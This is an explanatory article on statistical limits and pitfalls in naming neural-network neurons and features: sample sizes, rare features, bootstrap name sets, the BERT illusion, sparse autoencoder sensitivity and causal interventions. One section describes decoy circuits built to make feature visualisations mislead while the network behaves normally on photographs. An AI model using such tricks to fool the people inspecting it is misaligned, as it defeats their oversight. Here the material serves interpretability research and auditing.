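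The correction for trying many names is surprisingly cheap because k appears only inside a logarithm:

| Candidate names | Largest error with 10,000 inputs | Inputs needed, relative to one name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 2.9 times |
| 20,000 | 0.026 | 3.7 times |
| Every sequence of five words from a 20,000-word vocabulary | 0.052 | 14 times |

The last row matters because the theorem requires a finite list of names, and a language model that writes its own descriptions has no obvious one. Even an extremely long list only raises the limit from 0.014 to 0.052. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a similar result for deciding which of 3,840 neurons in the image classifier ResNet-101 belong to a circuit, a group of parts that work together. Correcting for all 3,840 decisions at once only about doubled the number of samples needed.

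A researcher can also avoid the correction by choosing the name on one set of inputs and testing it on another, because the test then involves only one name and k is 1. Without a second set, the rule of three needs adjusting too. If someone tries 1,000 names on the same inputs and picks one with no exceptions, the limit on its exception rate is about 10/n, because ln(1,000/0.05) is 9.9.

These limits have to hold whatever the true score is, so they are usually too cautious. If a single name has a true accuracy of 0.96, the accuracy measured on 10,000 inputs will be within about 0.004 of it 95% of the time, but the guaranteed limit is 0.014. The difference is greater for a name with no errors. After 800 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 0.048, which is 13 times the limit from the rule of three. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), which uses a related bound for explanations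 that combine a few yes-or-no features, calculates that one case requires about 2.9 million samples in theory and reports that far fewer are enough in practice. A large guaranteed error is therefore less reason to distrust a name than a small one is to trust it.

### When only ten inputs count

Accuracy uses every input, but selectivity and sensitivity don't. An input without the feature, for example, has no effect on sensitivity. Yan and colleagues handle this by replacing n in the formula with an effective sample size, the number of inputs that bear on the score:

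- for selectivity, the inputs that activate the neuron
- for sensitivity, the inputs that show the feature
- for intersection over union, the inputs that do either

The quantities in the paper's formulas have to be counts, although its main table defines them as fractions of the dataset. The derivation in the appendix uses counts, and the formula gives absurd results with fractions. The paper also calls sensitivity "recall", while *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by the same researchers, uses "recall" in the opposite way.

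Suppose there is only one name to test, and its feature appears in 0.1% of the same 10,000 inputs. Only about 10 inputs can then be used to estimate sensitivity, and r is √(3.69/20), or about 0.43. If the neuron responds to nine of the ten, the formula guarantees only that the true sensitivity is above 47%. Even an exact calculation gives a range from about 56% to almost 100%, so the uncertainty comes mainly from having so few inputs rather than from the formula being too cautious.

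| Share of inputs that show the feature | Inputs that bear on sensitivity, out of 10,000 | Largest error in sensitivity | Random inputs needed for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.043 | 7,400 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.14 | 74,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.43 | 740,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | No useful limit | 7.4 million |

The area under the ROC curve has the same problem when a feature is rare, because the formula uses ρ(1 − ρ)n instead of n, where ρ is the share of inputs that show the feature. When ρ is 0.1%, the limit is again 0.43.

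### Simulations with common and rare features

To check the theory, Yan and colleagues invented neurons and features whose true scores they knew. The neuron was active on 5% of inputs. For each dataset size, they drew 1,000 random datasets, measured the scores and recorded the largest error among the most accurate 95% of datasets. The figures below depend on the probabilities they chose.

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
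|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that show it | 5% | 0.1% |
| True accuracy | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| True selectivity | 60% | 1.8% |
| True sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Inputs that bear on selectivity, out of 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Inputs that bear on sensitivity, out of 10,000 | 500 | 10 |

Accuracy settled fastest for both the common and the rare feature. For the common feature, the area under the ROC curve came next, followed by selectivity, sensitivity and intersection over union, which were about equally slow. For the rare feature, sensitivity and the area under the ROC curve had much larger errors than selectivity and intersection over union, as expected from the effective sample sizes.

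The researchers suggest switching to a different score when a feature is rare, but this needs some care because accuracy and selectivity both failed their earlier label tests. Here a reasonable name gets 96.0% accuracy, and a name that fits fewer than one in fifty of the neuron's activations gets 95.1%. Selectivity does show how bad the second name is, but it was calculated from 500 inputs only because the simulated neuron fired on 5% of inputs, 50 times as often as the feature appeared. If a sparse autoencoder feature activates on 0.1% of inputs, its selectivity is also calculated from about ten inputs out of 10,000.

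A second simulation tested choosing among many names. Each of the 1,000 candidate names had a random frequency between 0.01% and 10% and a random amount of overlap with the neuron. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers picked the name with the best measured score and compared its true score with the highest true score among the candidates. The shortfall shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as expected from the theory, so halving it took four times as many inputs.

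They had no formula for correlation, the score they had recommended in their earlier work. In simulations with a feature present in 0.2% of inputs, the error in correlation shrank at about the same rate. Most scores behaved similarly for neurons in the final layer of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs.

The name chosen for a neuron can change as the sample grows. The researchers ran the automatic naming method CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 with four sample sizes, from 100 to 50,000 photographs. It named one neuron "merchandising" with one sample, "slogan" with another and "signage" with the other two. The researchers judged, from only a few examples, that larger samples gave more accurate names.

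### A set of names instead of one

If a slightly different sample would have produced a different name, it is more honest to report several. Yan and colleagues estimate how much the name depends on the sample with a standard statistical technique, the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new dataset from the probing dataset, with replacement, until it is the same size as the original. Some inputs appear more than once, and about 37% don't appear at all.
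2. Run the naming method on the new dataset and record the winning name.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each name wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add names to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

For example, if "reptile" won 70 runs, "python" 20, "snake" 6 and "scales" 4, the set would contain the first three names. Someone who ran the method only once would have found only one name.

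The researchers applied this to two naming methods on three image classifiers. On average, the most frequent name won the following share of runs, and covering 90% of the runs took this many names:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top name's share | CLIP-Dissect: names needed | Network Dissection: top name's share | Network Dissection: names needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.1 | 79.2% | 2.1 |
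| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.9 | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.6 | 27.8% | 7.0 |

The results for Network Dissection vary so much that nobody should assume a naming method that was stable on one network will be stable on another. A stable method also isn't necessarily accurate, since one that named every neuron "blue" would be perfectly stable.

The network has to process each input only once for all hundred runs, which limits the added computing time. With about 1,200 candidate names, the bootstrap added roughly 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time on ConvNeXt-Base. With 20,000 names, the bootstrap took longer than computing the activations, which the researchers attribute mostly to the way CLIP-Dissect calculates its score.

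They also prove that the set is very likely to contain the correct name. If the names in the set won 95 of the 100 runs, a correct name outside the set won at most five. The generalisation bound gives a minimum probability that any single run finds the correct name, and the binomial distribution then gives the maximum probability that it wins five runs or fewer. If each run had even a 50% chance of finding the correct name, this would practically never happen.

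Like the earlier bound, this guarantee requires a finite list of names, independent random sampling and a score between 0 and 1. It also requires the correct name to be on the list, with a true score higher than every other name's by some margin. If the score is accuracy, a lead of 0.046 gives a single run on a fresh sample of 10,000 inputs, with 1,000 names on the list, at least a 95% chance of finding the correct name. With a lead of 0.01, the researcher would need about 212,000 inputs for the same chance. Names with nearly the same meaning, such as "town" and "small city", could easily have scores closer than that.

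The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, which they aren't, because they all reuse one probing dataset. If that dataset contains an unusual number of pythons, most of the resampled datasets will too, and the wrong name may win nearly every time. A large set of names is a useful warning, but when the set contains only one name, the stated probability probably overstates how reliable that name is.

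### Paying for rare features

Adding random inputs reduces random error slowly. Going from 10,000 inputs to a million cuts the guaranteed limit on the error by a factor of ten. Extra inputs don't correct for a badly chosen distribution. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray classifier that doctors believe detects cloudy lungs, but that actually responds to markings a particular hospital puts on its images. If the markings in the probing dataset appear on exactly the images that show cloudy lungs, "cloudy lungs" and "hospital markings" will score the same as names for the neuron, however many images the dataset contains. More images would shrink the error limit towards zero, even for a name that fails at another hospital. The highest-scoring name might also change with a different dataset.

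When a feature is rare, drawing examples of it takes far fewer inputs than sampling images at random. A thousand drawn curves in the right orientation give a thousand inputs for estimating sensitivity. If such curves appeared in 0.1% of image patches, it would take about a million random patches to get as many. The error limit is about 0.04 either way, but the estimate from drawings applies only to drawn curves, and a faint curve in a cluttered photograph may be harder to detect.

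Researchers who study language models can often search for real examples instead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes how some use a feature's name to filter a large collection of text for relevant passages. Others start with passages that activate the feature, derive short word patterns with gaps from them, and search for new passages that match. These searches take little compute per passage, but they find only passages that fit the name or pattern.

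Targeted inputs are especially useful when a neuron's misses follow a pattern. In a sparse autoencoder, a general feature such as "maths" sometimes fails to activate on passages about algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature activates in its place, a problem called feature absorption. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is about maths and one in 20 of those is about algebra. A researcher would need about 60,000 random passages for a 95% chance of seeing one about algebra, and a single miss wouldn't reveal the pattern, whereas testing 20 passages written about algebra probably would.

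Targeted inputs can't directly show how often something happens in ordinary use, because the researcher decided how many to include. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) addresses this problem for outputs so rare that a feasible number of random samples would probably never produce one. Two of its four methods sample from a narrower distribution in which the rare output is more common, then reweight the results, as the crowd-work study of neuron names did. Reweighting works only if the researcher knows how much more likely each input became. That is possible for photographs selected from ImageNet, but not for drawn curves, which had no chance of appearing in ImageNet. A researcher therefore has to report results for drawings and photographs separately.

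## What a large sample can still miss

A larger sample makes a score more precise, but only for the neuron tested and the kind of input sampled. Testing a neuron on a million ImageNet photographs won't show how it responds to an X-ray. If researchers collect a million passages because they activate a feature, the sample will leave out any passage where the feature should have activated but didn't. Fixing these problems requires different inputs, a different unit or a different experiment.

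### A name that changes with the dataset

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, represents each sentence in its final layer with 768 numbers, one per neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences from different collections of text most strongly activated neuron 221. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. Those from online novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections could have confidently said what the neuron responds to, and more sentences from the same collection would probably have increased that confidence.

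To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four corpora (collections of text): the Quora questions, a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. Two annotators read each list of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. Some lists contained the top ten sentences for a neuron. Others contained the top ten for a random direction (a random mixture of the layer's neurons) or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus each list came from, but not which type of list it was.

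| Type of list | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe their sample as 25 neurons, but their breakdown by corpus adds up to 25 lists, so this average may come from only a few neurons. The annotators' counts also varied a lot, with one finding 40 patterns in 25 lists and another finding 23 in 40 lists.

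The main explanation is geometric. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a neuron is one direction in that space. The sentences that activate it most are the points farthest in that direction. The four corpora occupy mostly separate regions, so a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its position. The sentences farthest in the direction of neuron 221 therefore differ from corpus to corpus. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the farthest sentences within any one corpus tend to resemble each other. An annotator notices the resemblance and takes it for the meaning of the neuron.

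Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, where 1 means the distributions are identical. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both figures are small, so closeness may be only part of the explanation.

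The annotators saw only top-ten lists, so the study mainly tests the choice of corpus. It doesn't show that a name based on the whole range of activation would change as easily. Another of its analyses comes closer to showing this, because it covered weak activations as well as strong ones. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four at once, so some directions in BERT do have a consistent meaning. But fewer than one in ten of the trends in any one corpus held in all of them.

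It is sensible to test a neuron's name only on inputs the network normally receives if the network has one training set and one job, but people give language models text of every kind. Gorton tested InceptionV1 this way, taking examples from ImageNet because the network was trained on it. The illusion in BERT also led Gorton to sample the whole range of activation, but all the examples still came from ImageNet.

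Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a name on several datasets. A name that works on four datasets could still fail on a fifth, but one failure is enough to show that it needs correcting. The drawn curves served as another dataset for neuron 3b:379, because they look nothing like the photographs its name was based on.

### Silence where there should be a response

Changing the dataset won't reveal which inputs a neuron misses if researchers still choose inputs by how strongly they activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* looked for such misses in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million, and kept the 2,061 that were common enough to test and still activated on short extracts. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of how easy they were to interpret. Yet when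 a language model wrote new passages to resemble passages that had activated them, 82 of the 1,347 activated on at most half of the new ones, and 23 activated on at most a fifth.

The new passages might have been poor imitations, so the researchers had people judge 102 passages without knowing where each came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature, the judges rated 79% indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 that had activated one. Poor writing therefore can't explain most of the misses, although a feature might depend on some detail that people don't notice. Inaccurate names can't explain them either, because the language model was given only the examples. These figures may understate the problem, since the researchers had already excluded 79% of the features, including all the rare ones.

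One known cause is feature absorption, as when an algebra feature keeps a general maths feature from activating on algebra. Suppose a network represents a passage about algebra as m + a, where m is what all maths passages share and a is what distinguishes algebra. An autoencoder could describe the passage with two active features, one for m and one for a. But a single algebra feature with the direction m + a describes it just as accurately, and training favours descriptions with fewer active features. The maths feature then responds only to maths other than algebra. A person who reads its top examples won't notice the gap, because all of them are about maths.

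In the same study, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. This may be partly because larger autoencoders have room for more specific features.

A feature can also fail to activate because unrelated features score higher. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied autoencoders that give every feature a score on each input, keep the k highest and set the rest to zero. They counted how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. They trained autoencoders of three sizes on GPT-2, with three values of k for each size. The table gives averages for rare features, which they defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

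| Setting | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.645 |
| k = 64 | 0.591 |
| k = 128 | 0.497 |
| 3,072 features | 0.575 |
| 6,144 features | 0.589 |
| 12,288 features | 0.570 |

The size of the autoencoder made little difference, but rare features became less reliable as k, the number of features kept, increased. Scores are closer together further down the ranking, so a larger k puts the cut-off among features with nearly equal scores. With k at 128, the scores of the last feature kept and the first one rejected differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of inputs, compared with 10% when k was 32. A slight change of wording can reorder features with such close scores. One rare feature ranked 128th on a sentence, just above the cut-off, but 155th on a paraphrase, so it switched off. Active features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest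 from it.

The two studies disagree about which autoencoder settings reduce sensitivity. In the 2025 study, sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew and rose when more features were active at once. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that it fell when more features were active, and that size had almost no effect in GPT-2. Their averages for each setting cover only rare features, and common features stayed active on more than 95% of paraphrases even when size and the number of active features increased together. They also averaged the network's activations over a whole text before checking which features were active, whereas autoencoders learn mainly from single tokens. Until someone runs both tests on the same autoencoders, it is hard to say which settings give more reliable features.

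Huang, Jiang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem during training by adding a penalty when a feature active on the original text fell too close to its nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555. It helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in Gemma 2 9B.

Some features may properly depend on wording. A feature for the word "purchase" should not activate on a paraphrase that uses "buy" instead. Failing to activate on a paraphrase therefore counts against a feature's name only if the name refers to the meaning. To find inputs that a feature misses, a researcher has to choose inputs because they fit the name or resemble known examples, such as paraphrases, generated passages or drawn curves, and only then look at the activations.

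### Behaviour outside the sample

Photographs and optimised images usually serve as a check on each other. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the two give completely different answers. Their first method replaces a neuron F with a small circuit that also contains a decoy, D, and a classifier, E. The classifier distinguishes photographs from the images that feature visualisation produces. If E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image, the circuit in effect computes

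A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is larger than any activation. Suppose that F is 30, D is 70 and k is 1,000. On a photograph, the first term is zero and A is 30, the same as F. During feature visualisation, the second term is zero and A is 70, the same as D. Since D has no effect on photographs, Geirhos and colleagues could give it any preferred image they liked, and they chose pictures such as the *Mona Lisa*. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When they used the method on the whole final layer of InceptionV1, to give each neuron the visualisation of another, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

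Their second method needs no classifier, because optimised images usually activate neurons much more strongly than photographs do. In one layer of ResNet-50, they added a term to each unit that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything seen with photographs. All 512 units then had almost the same visualisation, although they still responded differently from one another to photographs and the network's accuracy didn't change.

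In these networks, a large sample of photographs leads to the right name for a neuron in ordinary use, while the optimised image is misleading. But even millions of photographs would give hardly any sign of the decoy, which is as much a part of the neuron's behaviour as its response to photographs. If the decoy responded to something a person might submit, such as an image with a special mark, the sample would miss behaviour that matters in practice.

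A circuit like this is unlikely to form by accident, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for a milder version of the problem in the ordinary InceptionV1. They used the final layer, where each neuron stands for a known label. For each label, they compared the activations that photographs and the optimised image produced in earlier layers. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the activations for crocodile photographs were no more similar to those for the optimised crocodile image than to those for photographs of flowers or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third. This suggests that optimised images can excite the right neuron by a different route through the network than photographs do. The result is weaker evidence about curve detectors, because an image optimised for layer 3b passes through far fewer layers in which its route could differ.

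In ResNet-50, 156 channels (0.69% of the total) never activated on any ImageNet training image. Their visualisations looked as normal as those of other channels. InceptionV1 had no such channels.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing a neuron's highest and lowest activations guarantees little about its response to other inputs. Suppose someone knows only that the neuron belongs to a neural network, which inputs give it its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. For a new input, the safest guess is the midpoint between those activations, which could be wrong by half the range. No method can do better in the worst case, or even reliably tell whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom. This is because two networks can share the same highest and lowest points and differ greatly everywhere else.

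This limits what can be guaranteed, but it doesn't mean that optimised images usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't regard the method as a dead end. Researchers also rarely use it alone, and Olah and colleagues consider an optimised image combined with photographs a strong argument. Comparing the *Mona Lisa* with the photographs that excite the same neuron would show that something was wrong, but a decoy that resembled what the neuron really responds to would be much harder to spot.

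Drawings are a useful third kind of input, alongside photographs and optimised images. The grid of drawn curves showed that small changes can greatly alter a curve neuron's activation, which the photographs had not revealed. When different kinds of input disagree, a researcher should investigate why instead of trusting whichever kind suggests the neater name for the neuron. Reading the weights is another safeguard, since the classifier and the decoy are extra parts with their own connections. This matters most to an outside auditor, who has to consider that someone may have deliberately altered the network.

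### When the neuron is the wrong unit

Even with well-chosen inputs, a researcher could fail to find a good description of a neuron because no single description fits it. If a network has more features than neurons, as the idea of superposition suggests, many of its features will be combinations of neurons. Testing one neuron on more inputs would then measure its confusing behaviour more precisely, but would not produce a single description that fits it.

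Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50 with 256 directions in the same layer. They found the directions with K-means, which sorts images into groups with similar activations and represents each group by its centre. Using a program that compares pictures, they found that the five top images for a direction were more similar to each other than those for a neuron. The program was also better at predicting which of two images would activate a direction more than it was for a neuron, including when neither image was extreme. The conclusions largely held for three sets of brain recordings.

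These results favour directions, but the first comparison gives K-means an advantage over neurons. K-means groups images that produce similar activations, so the top images for a group are likely to look alike. A similar effect produced false patterns in BERT, where neighbouring sentences resembled each other. The prediction test is better evidence because it goes beyond the top images, but the program is only a rough substitute for a person. When Klindt and colleagues checked it against human answers, it scored at most 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

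Gorton found more specific examples by using sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1. Neuron 376 in layer 3b responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder seemed to split it into one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Earlier attempts to classify neuron 44 in the second layer had failed, and the autoencoder divided it into features for changes in brightness at several angles, colour contrasts and more complex patterns. Gorton thinks these cases are typical but did not test that systematically.

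Another approach is to describe a group of neurons together. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) argue that studying one neuron's preferred input at a time is insufficient and sometimes misleading. They collected activations from a million images and used a statistical method to find properties that explain how a whole layer's responses vary, such as the angle of an edge. In each of InceptionV1's first two layers, the method recovered all seven properties they had expected. They judged this from optimised images, and they acknowledge that people tend to see the property they are looking for.

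Olah and colleagues don't claim that every neuron is a good unit. They define a feature as a direction and treat a single neuron as one convenient case. They see neurons with several meanings as an obstacle because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight could stand for 25 different connections. They base their view that neurons are usually understandable on thousands of hours of study. *Curve Detectors* rests its case on the agreement between many kinds of test, and argues that if they all agree, the team is unlikely to have missed anything big.

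For 3b:379, the agreement between methods is convincing. Gorton's autoencoder covered only the part of layer 3b that uses five-by-five filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. It could have learned any direction there, yet some of its features closely matched the known curve neurons. But the agreement does not extend to the whole layer. The autoencoder also found curve features where no curve neuron existed, and testing the ten curve neurons could not have revealed these features with any number of inputs.

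In the BERT study, annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. In AlexNet, by contrast, random mixtures of channels matched far fewer labels than the original channels did. But many of the BERT patterns came from the choice of corpus, so their frequency is poor evidence about whether neurons in that layer have any special status.

Comparing units directly takes little extra work once the inputs have labels, because the activation of any direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations that the researcher has already recorded. Using the same labeled photographs, the researcher can calculate how well "curve" fits the neuron 3b:379, a sparse autoencoder feature, and a mixture of several neurons. They should test on inputs they did not use to find the directions, because a method that searches for clean directions will find some that look clean by chance.

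### Responding to a feature and being used for it

A neuron can be correctly labeled a curve detector and still have almost no effect on the network's answer. Tests with inputs can prove that curves excite the neuron, which is what the OpenAI team meant by causality, but they give only correlational evidence about its role in the answer. Testing that role causally requires changing the neuron's activation directly and recording the output.

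The OpenAI team wrote a prototype program that traces the curves in a picture using the activations of InceptionV1's curve neurons. It works well enough to show that those activations contain information about curves. But the program uses that information itself, so the tracing doesn't show whether InceptionV1 uses it too.

Geirhos and colleagues describe an older example from computational neuroscience, by Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski. Some units in an artificial network looked like edge detectors when judged by what excited them, but their outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. Silent channels are the extreme case, since their visualisations look ordinary but they contribute nothing when the network classifies photographs.

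Huang, Geiger and colleagues, who found that 300 high-scoring names for GPT-2 XL neurons often failed on new sentences, also tested whether such names identify neurons that the model uses. They relied on a technique called an interchange intervention. To test whether a neuron carries the year in a sentence, a researcher would:

1. Run the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
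2. Run "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

The real experiments changed groups of neurons and covered numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations. About 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total, had names related to these subjects. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and completing a sentence with the capital of a country. For each task, the researchers changed between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons and measured how often the output changed as predicted.

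One experiment compared three ways of choosing neurons: at random, by the scores of names that mentioned the subject, or by how well the neurons' activations separated relevant tokens from others in the test prompts. On most tasks, neurons chosen by name had about the same effect as random ones. They had more effect on tasks about numbers, but still much less than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the subject, which was still hundreds of neurons. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

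Responses can still provide evidence about use, since the third method also relied on them and worked well. The failed approach chose neurons by names that GPT-4 had written and scored using a few passages. The comparison favours the third method, because it measured activations on the same prompts that the intervention used. Even so, it suggests that measuring responses carefully can help a researcher find neurons worth testing.

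The failure with single neurons also doesn't rule out that each one contributes. If hundreds of neurons encode the year, replacing the activation of one leaves the others with the original value, so the answer may not change. Huang, Geiger and colleagues accept that a task they didn't try might reveal an effect, although they think each failure weakens the case for a neuron's name. They conclude that individual neurons are not the best unit for studying what a model's activations do.

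Two neurons that fit the same description may also do different things. The same researchers suggest that a neuron in the first layer might detect a number, while one in a later layer might compare two numbers. "Numerical values" could describe what activates both, and showing them more passages containing numbers might never reveal the difference. A researcher could distinguish them by using a task that requires a comparison, replacing each neuron's activation, and recording which change affected the answer.

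The evidence that InceptionV1 uses its curve detectors comes largely from the weights connecting them to later neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. An interchange intervention could test this connection. A researcher would replace the activations of all the curve detectors with their activations on an image whose curves face the other way, then record how the later neurons and the final label change. Changing only some of the detectors would carry a greater risk that the others hide the effect.
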